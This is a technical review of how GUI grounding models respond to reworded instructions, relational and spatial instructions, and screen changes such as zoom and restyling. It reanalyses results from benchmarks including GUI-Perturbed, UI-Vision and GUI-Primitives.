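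The 84% is the share of failures found by the search that came from valid instructions. It isn't the model's failure rate, because it excludes instructions the model handled correctly. The search also keeps trying instructions until one makes the model fail. If a model missed 2% of valid instructions, independently of one another, a search that tried 50 of them per target would still find at least one failure for about 64% of targets. The search is therefore useful for collecting examples to study or train on, but it can't show how often users would encounter such failures.

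Other models also failed on many of the instructions that UGround-V1-7B failed on. Qwen2.5-VL-32B failed on 43.8% of them and UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 34.4%, well above their ordinary out-of-box rates of 28.4% and 20.6%. This suggests that the search found difficulties that the models share. But Operator failed on 12.5% and Jedi-7B on 75.0%, about their ordinary rates, so the selected instructions were no harder for those two models than the rest of the benchmark. All of these figures are rough because each comparison used only around 32 instructions.

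### Four equivalent wordings

Shi and colleagues tested paraphrases of ordinary benchmark instructions and found more inconsistency than Jandial and colleagues did. GPT-4o wrote three alternatives to each of the 564 instructions in OSWorld-G-R, the rewritten version of OSWorld-G, and people checked that the wordings were unambiguous and meant the same thing. The resulting test, OSWorld-G-R-Variants, has 2,256 instructions. The models used greedy decoding, so differences between wordings are not sampling noise.

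To test whether their training method made a model more consistent, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B both to find targets from instructions and to write instructions for known targets. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote four instructions for each target and then made four attempts to follow each one. It earned a reward for writing an instruction only if the instruction was close in meaning to the original and at least one attempt hit the target. The second condition excludes wrong instructions that pass the similarity check. For instance, "Click the star to follow the repository" scored 0.86 for similarity to "Click star to save this page", above the 0.85 threshold, although it refers to a different button.

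The table shows the results for the original model, the finished BiGrounder-4B and four variants of the training. The last two columns are differences between earlier columns. Original accuracy minus the all-correct rate is the share of targets that the model hit with the original wording but missed with at least one alternative. The any-correct rate minus original accuracy is the share that it missed with the original wording but hit with at least one alternative.

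| Training | Original wording | Any-correct | All-correct | Gap | Hit, then missed | Missed, then hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 65.3% | 73.4% | 56.0% | 17.4 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| Supervised, both directions | 65.7% | 73.6% | 56.8% | 16.8 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| + reinforcement on finding targets only | 67.4% | 74.5% | 58.2% | 16.3 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| + varied instructions from a frozen model | 68.2% | 75.0% | 59.1% | 15.9 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
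| + varied instructions from the current model | 68.8% | 75.2% | 60.1% | 15.1 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Full method (BiGrounder-4B) | 69.5% | 75.3% | 60.5% | 14.8 | 9.0 | 5.8 |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the 17.4-point gap means that about 98 of the 564 targets had mixed results. Rewording fixed nearly as many failures as it caused. The gap slightly understates the inconsistency, because 54 items ask for something that isn't on the screen and the model almost never declines. If nearly all the mixed results come from the other 510 items, about 19% of those items had mixed results.

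Shi and colleagues interpret the smaller gap after training as lower sensitivity to wording. The last two columns make me doubt that this interpretation is fully right.

Almost all of the reduction comes from targets that the model used to miss with the original wording. The share of targets it hit with the original wording but missed with an alternative barely changed, from 9.3% to 9.0%. Training made the model more accurate, but the proportion of its original hits that it lost when the wording changed fell only from about 14% to 13%.

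The reduction in the gap is also small, at 2.6 points, or about 15 targets. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so the reduction could be chance. The real error is probably smaller because the models share the same targets. On instructions that the model wrote for itself during reinforcement learning, the gap shrank much more, from about 15.6 to 8.5 points. The consistency it gained on its own phrasing seems to have carried over only partly to GPT-4o's phrasing.

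Shi and colleagues then used both models as executors, with GPT-4o as the planner. Switching to BiGrounder-4B raised the success rate from 68.9% to 72.4% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and from 40.2% to 42.8% on OSWorld. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points. The gains look real, but they don't show that consistency was responsible, because BiGrounder-4B is also more accurate with a single wording.

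Paraphrasing mattered much more here than in the Windows experiment, partly because accuracy was lower to begin with. Models almost always succeeded on the clear instructions that Jandial and colleagues reworded, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B hit only 65.3% of targets with the original OSWorld-G-R instructions. When a test has many borderline items, small changes are more likely to alter the result.

The paraphrases also went further, because GPT-4o had instructions to vary the "wording, sentence structure, or perspective" and could use other spatial references or emphasise other visual attributes. It was not supposed to add or remove critical details, but some of the alternatives probably resemble the changes of perspective that caused problems on the Windows screenshots.

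The two results differ partly because an out-of-box rate counts individual instructions, while the gap counts targets with any disagreement among four instructions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 2.5% of the reworded clear instructions. If each target had four wordings and each miss fell on a different target, that rate would produce mixed results for 10% of targets. This is closer to the 17.4-point gap, so the two experiments disagree less than they appear to.

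### Appearance, function and intent

Other tests compare descriptions of a target's appearance with descriptions of its purpose. For *MMBench-GUI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 write "basic" and "advanced" instructions for elements on six platforms. Basic instructions describe appearance and approximate position, such as "A circular icon with a white background and a magnifying glass symbol in black". Advanced instructions describe the function without visual or positional terms, such as "Search some latest posts". Claude wrote three versions of each type. People then revised them and selected one, which gave 1,787 items of each type.

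The strongest model in the original tests, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, hit about 84.5% of targets with basic instructions and 67.5% with advanced ones, averaged across platforms in proportion to their number of items. The drop was largest on Windows, from 78.6% to 51.8%. In newer results that Shi and colleagues collected, Qwen3-VL-32B also dropped, from about 93% to 78%. BiGrounder-4B dropped much less, from about 90% to 85%, so training can evidently close much of this gap.

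Almost all the targets appear with both types of instruction, so differences between targets can't explain much of the drop. The flip rate is still unknown, because the benchmark reports only averages. Advanced instructions also require some knowledge of what software controls do, so a model may miss a target because it lacks that knowledge rather than because it fails to connect two descriptions of the same thing.

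*UI-E2I-Synth* (2025) introduced UI-I2E-Bench, which labels each instruction as explicit or implicit. An explicit instruction names the element, such as the field where a subscriber types an email address, whereas the reader of an implicit one has to infer it. Chen and colleagues list scores for UI-TARS-72B of 80.9% on explicit instructions and 69.4% on implicit ones, and for GTA1-32B of 91.4% and 78.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is an exception, scoring slightly higher on implicit instructions.

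A new description can also make a target easier to find. Chen and colleagues rewrote the ScreenSpot-Pro instructions from four perspectives (appearance, function, location and intent) and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each set. The model scored substantially higher on the appearance, function and intent versions than on the originals. The location version is not among these, which fits the weak results for purely positional descriptions on the Windows screenshots.

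If the model could always use the best version of the instruction for each target, its score would be 76% higher in relative terms, or about 47% if the baseline is the 26.8% that Chen and colleagues list for this model. This is an any-correct rate, and an agent couldn't reach it simply by rewording, because it wouldn't know which version had produced the right click. But it shows that the model can find many targets that it misses when tested with a single wording.

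Rewording an instruction can provide some of the benefit even when the rewriter doesn't know the target. In *MEGA-GUI* (2025), a model that sees the screenshot and the original instruction, but not the marked target, rewrites the instruction to be more specific. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 65.6% to 70.8% with UI-TARS-72B as the grounding model.

Chen and colleagues built the same idea into their UI-Ins models, which restate the instruction from a useful perspective before clicking. Removing this step from both stages of training lowered the 7B model's score by 10.4 points on UI-I2E-Bench but only 2.3 points on ScreenSpot-v2. A developer who tested only on ScreenSpot-v2 would have seen little reason to care about varied instructions.

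### When the instruction is at fault

All of these tests assume that the new instructions are valid. If an instruction is ambiguous or wrong, a miss isn't evidence about the model. Chen and colleagues inspected 1,909 examples from three popular grounding datasets and found flaws in 23.3% of the instructions, such as matching several elements on the screen or none. These datasets are mainly for training, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the benchmarks, but it shows how easily flawed instructions get into a dataset.

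Automated checking helps but still lets errors through. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write new instructions and check that each referred only to its target. They then inspected 1,542 results by hand and found an error rate of just under 8%.

Jandial and colleagues likewise used GPT-4.1 to both write and check the instructions, so its check could have missed its own mistakes. Their manual review should have removed many of these, but they don't report how many remained. If 8% of their instructions were still wrong and every model missed the target on all of those, the errors would account for more than half of Operator's out-of-box rate of 13.5%, and Operator's real weakness with varied descriptions would be modest. They would account for less than a third of OS-Atlas-7B's rate and about a tenth of Jedi-7B's.

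## Tests that identify the target by its position

Three other benchmarks test relational instructions more closely than Jandial and colleagues did, and most models do badly on all of them. The experiments give conflicting evidence about the cause. Models may be unable to work out the spatial relation, or they may fail at candidate localization, which means finding the elements an instruction could refer to before choosing among them.

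### The same web targets, with and without their names

Wang and colleagues built GUI-Perturbed from 390 steps in Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded web tasks. The dataset stores each page's underlying structure, so a program can redraw the page and look up where every element is. For each step, the program finds the interactive element nearest to the target, called the anchor, and works out whether the target is above, below, left or right of it. It then fills in two instruction templates, one direct (such as "Click on 'Submit' button") and one relational (such as "Click on the button above 'Email'").

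Because the program chooses the element nearest the button as the anchor, no other control can stand between the button and Email. The instruction could still be ambiguous, since a second button slightly to one side might also count as "above Email". The researchers reviewed every step by hand and rejected those with a wrong box, an unrealistic page or an ambiguous instruction.

They tested three models that share one architecture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general vision-language model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further on GUI data, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks.

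| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | Direct | Relational | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8% | 86.9% | 45.0% | 42 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7% | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4% | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27 |

Both instructions refer to the same target on the same screenshot, so small or crowded targets can't explain the drop. The models can evidently click these targets when the instruction names them. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's net change of 56 points also means that at least 56% of its results flipped.

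UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 0.9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-v2 but 10 points lower on relational instructions. A developer who chose between them by ScreenSpot-v2 score would get the model that is worse at following relational instructions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on GUI data made UI-TARS better at matching names but worse at spatial relations, and that reinforcement learning then reversed the decline. This is plausible but hard to establish from three models. The training recipe for UI-TARS-1.5 is not public, and GTA1's training differed in its examples as well as its method.

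The study has no human baseline, and people might also fail on some of the relational instructions. Faulty instructions could account for a good part of GTA1-7B's 27-point drop, but they can't explain why it found nearly twice as many targets as UI-TARS-1.5-7B, since both models received the same 390 instructions.

### Reasoning before the click

The figures above average two runs, one in which the model gave only its action and one in which it first wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning reduced UI-TARS-1.5-7B's drop from 63.3 points to 48.7 and helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B with relational instructions. Wang and colleagues infer that these models can see the information they need but often don't use it unless they reason step by step. On direct instructions, where there is little to work out, reasoning sometimes caused errors.

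GTA1-7B did worse with reasoning on both kinds of instruction. It hit 63.1% of relational targets with reasoning, compared with an implied rate of about 68.5% without it. The unfamiliar format may partly explain the drop, since the model's training had rewarded outputting only coordinates and the researchers had to adapt a reasoning prompt from UI-TARS.

The researchers also sorted examples of failures into types, but did not count them. Sometimes a model clicked the wrong part of the right element, or produced a goal that was not in the instruction. Given "Click on the button above 'May 17th 2023'", one model produced the goal of saving a cooking activity to the user's favourites.

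Another instruction was "Click on the link to the left of 'Side effects'". The model correctly identified the link as "Interactions" in its written reasoning, but then clicked a link on the right. Wang and colleagues call this a spatial reasoning error, but it seems closer to another of their error types, in which a model names the right element and gives the wrong coordinates. Better spatial reasoning wouldn't fix that kind of failure, and hit-or-miss scoring counts it as a miss, just as it would a misunderstanding of "left".

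### Spatial instructions on desktop software

The weakness also appears outside web pages and in more than one family of models. Nayak, Jian and colleagues (2025) built *UI-Vision* from screenshots of 83 open-source desktop applications, with an average of 71 labelled elements per screen. Its 1,772 basic items give a short name such as "Actions", and its 1,772 functional items describe what an element does. For the 1,935 spatial items, they found the nearest labelled boxes in four directions and wrote questions such as "What is directly above the 'Exit' button?"

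The table combines their results with later ones from *GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026), *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026) and *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026).

| Model | Basic | Functional | Spatial | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-V1-72B | 27.9% | 26.7% | 14.9% | Nayak and colleagues |
| UI-TARS-72B | 31.4% | 30.5% | 14.7% | Nayak and colleagues |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 28.8% | 27.5% | 10.7% | Xie, Tian and colleagues |
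| GUI-Cursor | 35.0% | 31.2% | 12.1% | *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.0% | 27.9% | 1.2% | Xie, Tian and colleagues |
| UI-Venus-72B | 45.6% | 42.3% | 23.7% | Xie, Tian and colleagues |
| GroundGUI-8B | 46.3% | 43.5% | 26.3% | Xie, Tian and colleagues |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 63.2% | 55.6% | 30.9% | *POINTS-GUI-G* |

In the original tests, UGround-V1-72B had the best spatial score, which was about half its basic score. POINTS-GUI-G-8B has since more than doubled both scores, but its spatial score is still about half its basic score. Models have improved on spatial items at roughly the same rate as on other items.

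Newer models score higher overall. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* gives an average of 70.0% for Qwen-UI-Agent-27B. A model could reach that average by scoring 70% in all three categories, or by scoring 90% on basic and functional items and 30% on spatial ones.

Unlike the web experiment, UI-Vision doesn't use the same targets in each category. Its spatial items come more often from creative software such as Blender, where screens are crowded and models do worst, but this explains little of the gap. Reweighting UI-TARS-72B's basic results to match the mix of applications in the spatial items lowers its basic score only from 31.4% to about 30.1%, still twice its spatial score. The spatial targets might also be smaller, which this adjustment wouldn't account for.

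Scores close to zero on this benchmark may reflect problems other than poor spatial reasoning. Nayak and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 1.2% of basic targets, 0.8% of functional ones and 0.5% of spatial ones, although it scores about 27% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Because it does about equally badly in all three categories, a problem with its coordinates or output format is more likely than a problem with spatial relations. Qwen3-VL-8B's score of 1.2% on spatial targets is more puzzling because its basic and functional scores are normal. The spatial items are worded as questions, so the model may have answered some of them in words instead of giving a point.

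Training can improve spatial scores. Xie, Tian and colleagues made GroundGUI-8B by training Qwen3-VL-8B on 633,000 instructions, some of them spatial, and then on examples from a dataset that shares many screenshots with UI-Vision. They removed identical screenshots, but similar ones may have helped the model. GTA1's lead on web pages may have a related cause. Wang and colleagues list UI-Vision among its training data, so it may have had more practice with relational instructions.

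### Where the missed clicks land

*GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) records where clicks went when they missed. The benchmark has 994 items in 497 minimal pairs. Each pair has one anchor and two designated candidates, one for each instruction. In one pair, the first instruction refers to the element above "replace" and the second to the element below it.

There are seven relations, with 142 items each:

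- left or right of the anchor
- above or below it
- inside or outside a panel (containment)
- in the same row or column (alignment)
- nearest or farthest (proximity)
- position in a list
- fully visible or partly hidden (occlusion)

The screenshots for 290 items are real ones from UI-Vision. A program drew the other 704, including all those for containment and occlusion.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 19 models, scoring 31.3% on the full benchmark and 32.4% on 185 items that human annotators had checked. GPT-5 scored 26.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.0% on the full benchmark. The only GUI specialist, OS-Atlas-Base-7B, scored 10.1%. Neither this study nor GUI-Perturbed includes the newest frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

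The next table shows where clicks landed, pooled across all 19 models. A small share of outputs contained no usable coordinates, so the first three columns add up to slightly less than 100%.

| Relation | Correct target | Other candidate | Neither | Correct when inside a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90.3% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90.4% |
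| Proximity | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| Alignment | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Occlusion | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55.4% |
| Containment | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 54.8% |

Between 60 and 92% of clicks landed outside both candidates, depending on the relation. Clicks that landed inside a candidate usually hit the right one, except for containment and occlusion, where the choice was close to chance. Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures come from mislocating the candidates, not from misunderstanding the relation.

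They also repeated the count with a looser rule, which assigned a click to a candidate if it landed within one box diagonal of the candidate's centre. The alignment figure fell to 52.9%, so it isn't reliable. Containment and occlusion stayed at 53.9% and 55.7%. Each of those figures is based on more than 1,200 clicks, so models may be getting some information from the relation, but not much.

Jahin and Parvez describe the two targets in the containment test as an element and the panel that contains it. Every click on the inner element would then land inside both boxes, yet they report that no click did. This mismatch is a further problem with the containment result and makes it weak evidence about whether models understand "inside".

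### Is spatial reasoning missing, or candidate localization?

The two studies seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues call spatial reasoning "systematically deficient", while Jahin and Parvez say that models mostly use the relation correctly once they have found a candidate.

The high rates of correct choice between the candidates cover only clicks that landed on a candidate, so they leave out some failures to apply the relation. If a model ignores the word "above" and clicks the anchor itself, the click counts as "neither" because it is outside both candidates, even though the model found the anchor and then failed to apply the relation. Among the failures in which this was possible, 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's clicks and 21% of GPT-5's landed on or very near the anchor.

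GUI-Primitives also lacks instructions that name the same targets directly, so there is no way to tell how many clicks would have missed even with a direct instruction. Across ten models, accuracy on GUI-Primitives has a rank correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. We'd expect a correlation like this if both benchmarks largely measure the ability to find small elements, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.98.

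GUI-Perturbed includes both direct and relational instructions, and the models it tests hit 87 to 93% of the targets when given the direct ones. Their failures on relational instructions must therefore arise between reading the description and choosing an element. The models may fail to find the anchor, fail to find the candidates near it, or choose the wrong candidate.

### Marking the two candidates

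Jahin and Parvez tried to separate locating the two candidates from choosing between them by putting numbered marks on both and asking models for the number of the right one. Accuracy rose from 30% to 87% for GPT-5, from 22% to 57% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 10% to 52% for OS-Atlas-Base-7B.

Guessing between two marks would give 50%, so these gains should be measured from there. OS-Atlas-Base-7B's gain of 42 points is therefore no evidence that it can interpret relations, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did only slightly better than guessing. Only GPT-5's result is convincing, because even if it guessed on every item it couldn't solve, a score of 87% would mean that it solved about 74% of the items without guessing.

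Claude Opus 4.7's score rose only from 31% to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Jahin and Parvez suggest that the marks added little because the model already handles the unmarked screen in a similar way, but that wouldn't explain a score below chance. It seems more likely that the model had trouble using the marks or that the program misread its answers.

The marking test also provides a fairer comparison with people. Jahin and Parvez report human accuracy of 96.9%, 65 points above the best model. But the annotators only had to say which of two outlined boxes was correct, while the models had to find a point on an unmarked screen. GPT-5 scored 87% on the marking test, which is much like the human task, so its gap in choosing the right target is about 10 points. Even this may overstate the difference, because the human figure uses the majority answer of five people.

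When both candidates are marked, GPT-5 usually picks the one that is "above" or "to the left", but without the marks it often fails to locate either candidate from a relational instruction. Smaller models look weak both at locating the candidates and at choosing between them. When Gemma 3-4B's click landed inside a candidate, it was the wrong one about two-thirds of the time.

Reasoning doesn't always connect the two steps. When Jahin and Parvez prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to break the task down and reason about the relation, its accuracy rose by 0.5 points, well within chance. The model typically named the relation correctly and then gave the wrong coordinates, much as in the "Side effects" example.

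### Two readings of pair consistency

Pair consistency should help show whether models ignore the relation. If a model gets a share x of all items right, and its results on the two halves of a pair are independent, it should get both halves right in a share x² of the pairs. Nearly all the models fell below that.

Jahin and Parvez interpret this in two incompatible ways. In their results section, they write that "the relation word, not the picture, is what confuses the model". In their introduction, they say that clicks outside both candidates and incidental differences in wording also contribute, and that pair consistency therefore can't be interpreted without the candidate-level results.

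The more cautious reading is the better one, because pair consistency can fall below x² even if the two results are independent. Suppose a model hits a share a of "left of" items and a share b of "right of" items. Its expected pair consistency is then

$$ab \;\le\; \left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2$$

and the two sides are equal only if a = b. Pooled over the 19 models, the hit rates were about 23% for "left of" and 6% for "right of". A model with those rates would get both right in about 1.5% of pairs, whereas x² gives 2.2%. The shortfall needs no confusion about the relation, only one direction that is harder than the other.

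Some models ignore the relation on some pairs. Jahin and Parvez count two clicks as identical if they are closer than a tenth of the screenshot's shorter side, and they found identical clicks in 24% of GPT-5's paired failures and 37% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. But on a 1920 × 1080 screen the threshold is 108 pixels, and the icons on either side of a small anchor can easily be closer together than that. The measure therefore probably counts some clicks as identical even though they moved in response to the relation.

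### Opposite left-right biases

In GUI-Primitives, models scored an average of 17 points higher on "left of" than on "right of", and 15 of the 19 showed this bias. In GUI-Perturbed, models did better on "right" than on "left" or "above".

Jahin and Parvez suggest that models favour the left because common controls tend to be there. Wang and colleagues suggest that their result may reflect the training data or the order in which models process parts of an image. Neither explanation can be general if the bias reverses between test sets. Each bias seems more likely to depend on the screens in the test set. The "left" and "right" targets in both benchmarks are different elements, which may differ in size or in how easy they are to recognise. In the artificial screenshots, for example, a sidebar always fills the left edge.

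The artificial screens may also let a model hit some targets without reading the screen. When Jahin and Parvez gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the wrong screenshot, taken from another item with the same relation, it still scored 14.8%, two-thirds of its normal 22.0%. More than half of this model's normal hits come from list items, and the third item of a list is probably in much the same place on many of these screens, so some hits may come from a familiar layout.

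### Near-zero accuracy on real screenshots

Jahin and Parvez give separate accuracy figures for seven models on the 290 real-screenshot items. Six of the models hit no targets, and the seventh, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hit 2.8%. Jahin and Parvez say accuracy was essentially zero for every model, but their counts of where clicks landed imply about 11% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 combined.

Target size is part of the explanation. The median real target covers 0.05% of the image, compared with 1.3% for the artificial ones. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, that is the area of a square about 32 pixels wide, compared with one about 164 pixels wide. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much small targets matter even with ordinary instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro from a single view and 82.3% when a search procedure let it choose regions to enlarge. But ScreenSpot-Pro's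 targets are about as small as the real ones here, so size alone doesn't explain a fall from 57% to around 11%.

Jahin and Parvez use a looser score to argue that models choose the wrong element on real screens but miss only slightly on artificial ones. The score counts a click as correct if it lands within two target diagonals of the target's centre. Models scored 62 to 76% on artificial screens and 3 to 23% on real ones.

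The measure is too loose to support that argument. For a square target, the permitted circle has about 25 times the target's area, so it covers nearly a third of the screen for a typical artificial target. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision gave a default position at or near the top-left corner on almost half of all items, yet still scored 61.6% on the artificial ones. On a real toolbar, the circle around a 32-pixel icon includes several neighbouring icons, probably including the anchor. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23% by the loose measure and zero by the strict one. It would get these scores if it often clicked the anchor, or if its coordinates were slightly but consistently off.

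Coordinate errors are possible because commercial services shrink large screenshots and return coordinates for the smaller image. In one early test, GPT-5 clicked near (662, 541) when the target was around (1940, 1600) on a 3840-pixel-wide screen. Jahin and Parvez corrected this by shrinking images to at most 1,500 pixels themselves and converting the returned coordinates back to the original scale. They made such corrections to 43 of Claude Opus 4.7's 196 predictions on the human-checked items. They don't report how many predictions they corrected on this benchmark for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-4o-mini, which both scored zero on the real screenshots.

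A coordinate error in the commercial service can't explain all the near-zero scores, since OS-Atlas-Base-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B ran without the service and also scored zero. These models also did badly when Nayak and colleagues tested them on UI-Vision, where OS-Atlas-7B hit 3.7% of the spatial targets and Qwen2-VL-7B hit 1.5%. The combination of small targets, crowded screens and relational instructions probably explains most of the near-zero scores, though a remaining coordinate error could be lowering some of them.

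### How much relational instructions could lower an agent's accuracy

The accuracies from GUI-Perturbed can replace the invented figures in the earlier example of mixed instructions. If a share w of instructions is relational and the rest are direct, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's expected accuracy, as a percentage, is

$$91(1-w) + 35w = 91 - 56w$$

The same calculation works for the other two models in GUI-Perturbed.

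| Share of relational instructions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GTA1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.9% | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 82.7% | 85.4% | 90.1% |
| 30% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

If 2% of instructions are relational, UI-TARS-1.5-7B loses about one point, which hardly matters. If 30% are relational, it loses almost 17 points and no longer has an advantage over Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

None of these studies measured w, although Wang and colleagues say that relational instructions reflect how people naturally refer to things. Nayak and colleagues had general models describe each action in words for UGround to carry out. The example they give, "click the file button", is direct, but one example is not enough to estimate the average. Someone could measure w from records like the instructions that GPT-4o wrote as the planner when Shi and colleagues tested their executors. w has no clear meaning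 for an agent that uses a single model and never puts the step into words.

A planner has most reason to use a relation when a name isn't enough, as when every row of a table has its own "Delete" button. GUI-Perturbed excludes those cases because its reviewers rejected steps with duplicate targets, so its relational instructions refer to elements that a planner could have named. In the table, a planner would probably combine the name with the position and ask for the "Delete" button in the row for March. That gives the model more information than a purely relational instruction, so the drop may be smaller than 56 points in such cases. But it could also be larger, because the model would have to choose among a dozen identical buttons.

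## Tests that change the screen and keep the instruction the same

Most changes to the screen lower average accuracy less than relational instructions do, but they change the result for many individual targets. Setting browser zoom to 70% lowers models' accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and covering part of the target with another window lowers it far more. It is unclear why zooming out reduces accuracy, because it moves the target, shrinks it and removes detail all at once.

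### Zoom, restyling and smaller text

GUI-Perturbed, which supplied the paired direct and relational instructions, also has four renderings of each of its 390 web pages. One is the original. To make the others, a program changed the page in one of three ways:

- It shrank the whole page to 70%, as browser zoom does.
- It applied a random visual theme and shuffled the order of elements.
- It reduced the font sizes by up to 20%.

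Wang and colleagues tested three models on every rendering, with both kinds of instruction and with and without written reasoning. They therefore compared each change with the original page under 12 conditions, which gave 4,680 matched pairs per change.

| Change | Hit became miss | Miss became hit | Flip rate | Net drop | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points | 9 of 12 |
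| Restyled and reordered | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points | 0 of 12 |

Zoom and restyling changed almost the same number of results. Under zoom, twice as many hits became misses as misses became hits, while under restyling the two numbers were nearly equal, so overall accuracy barely changed. An agent that repeats the same workflow every day could still start failing after a redesign on steps that used to work, and improvements on other pages wouldn't help it.

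Restyling may also lower average accuracy by a small amount that the pooled figure understates. Only one comparison was significant, which could easily happen by chance in 12 tests, but all three models lost accuracy with direct instructions, by 1.3 to 2.8 points. With relational instructions, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.3.

The text result is weaker than it looks because most text shrank only slightly. The program multiplied each font size by 0.8 but never went below 11 pixels, so 16-pixel text shrank to 12.8 pixels, 12-pixel text shrank only to 11, and any 10-pixel text would have grown. At 70% zoom, 12-pixel text shrinks to 8.4 pixels. The experiment shows that models tolerate slightly smaller text, but it doesn't test text as small as that on the zoomed pages.

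### Have the models memorised positions?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the zoom results that models "encode absolute spatial positions at a fixed scale". They report seeing models click whatever element occupied the target's old position, but they don't say how often. On a crowded page, some wrong clicks would land there by chance. A convincing test would compare how often models click the old position with how often they click other elements equally far from the target.

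The hit rates suggest that models rely on exact positions only to a limited extent. If a page shrinks towards its top-left corner, a button at (1000, 600) moves to (700, 420), about 350 pixels away. A model that relied on the old position would nearly always miss it. The last column below gives the share of original hits that became misses, calculated from the published flip rates and net changes.

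| Model | Instruction | Original page | 70% zoom | Original hits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | Direct | 92.8% | 89.2% | 7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Direct | 91.0% | 84.9% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct | 86.9% | 83.6% | 9% |
| GTA1-7B | Relational | 65.8% | 57.8% | 22% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Relational | 35.0% | 29.6% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Relational | 45.0% | 40.1% | 24% |

With direct instructions, models kept about 90% of their original hits, so most of those hits can't have depended on exact positions. Models lost more of their hits with relational instructions, but those hits were unstable to begin with. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost about 20% of them when the only change was slightly smaller text.

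Shuffling the pages also moves elements but caused little net loss, which is further evidence against memorised positions. This evidence is weaker, because some targets may have moved only a short way. Neither result rules out looser habits, such as expecting a search box near the top of the page, because those habits would still work after zooming.

Wang and colleagues support their explanation by citing *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), which tested four agents on 48 variants of pages from five websites. It found that background colour, item size and position strongly influenced what the agents did, while font styling and text colour had little effect. But a bias towards large items near the top of a page doesn't show that an agent has memorised where a particular button was.

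The targets' smaller size and reduced detail could explain the zoom result just as well. At 70% zoom, a target has 49% of its original area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. Its label and icon also have about half as many pixels.

Losing image detail can greatly reduce grounding accuracy. In an early study of image quality, *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) reduced ScreenSpot-v2 screenshots to about 200,000 pixels, the area of a 448 × 448 image. OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 44.9%, and UGround-V1-7B's from 86.8% to 70.2%. Every element kept its position and size relative to the whole image, so memorised layouts can't explain the drop. However, this reduction is much more severe than 70% zoom. Blur, random noise, and changes to colour and contrast lowered accuracy much less, by at most 5.3 points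 (OS-Atlas-7B on blurred images).

Models may also have trouble converting a location in the image into pixel coordinates. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) argues that models trained at certain resolutions generally fail on other screen sizes because the mapping they learned doesn't carry over. This could matter when an agent moves to a larger monitor, but it is a less plausible explanation for errors under browser zoom, which normally doesn't change the screenshot's size.

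Two controls would help to separate these explanations:

1. **Shrink the page around the target's centre.** The target keeps its pixel position but loses size and detail, and a plain margin fills the rest of the image. If accuracy falls as much as it does under ordinary zoom, memorised positions are not needed to explain the loss.
2. **Draw the zoomed page with more pixels.** With 1.43 times as many pixels in each direction, every element regains its original pixel size while the layout stays zoomed out. If accuracy recovers, the cause was probably lost detail.

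The margin in the first control might itself cause errors, so the experiment also needs full-size pages with a similar margin.

### Moving the page by 28 pixels

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a position-only test in *MVP*. They added a 28-pixel border to ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots, which moves the contents slightly without shrinking them, and tested GTA1-7B with and without the border. Hits became misses on 7.3% of the items and misses became hits on 7.8%, so average accuracy barely changed even though the result flipped on about 15% of the items.

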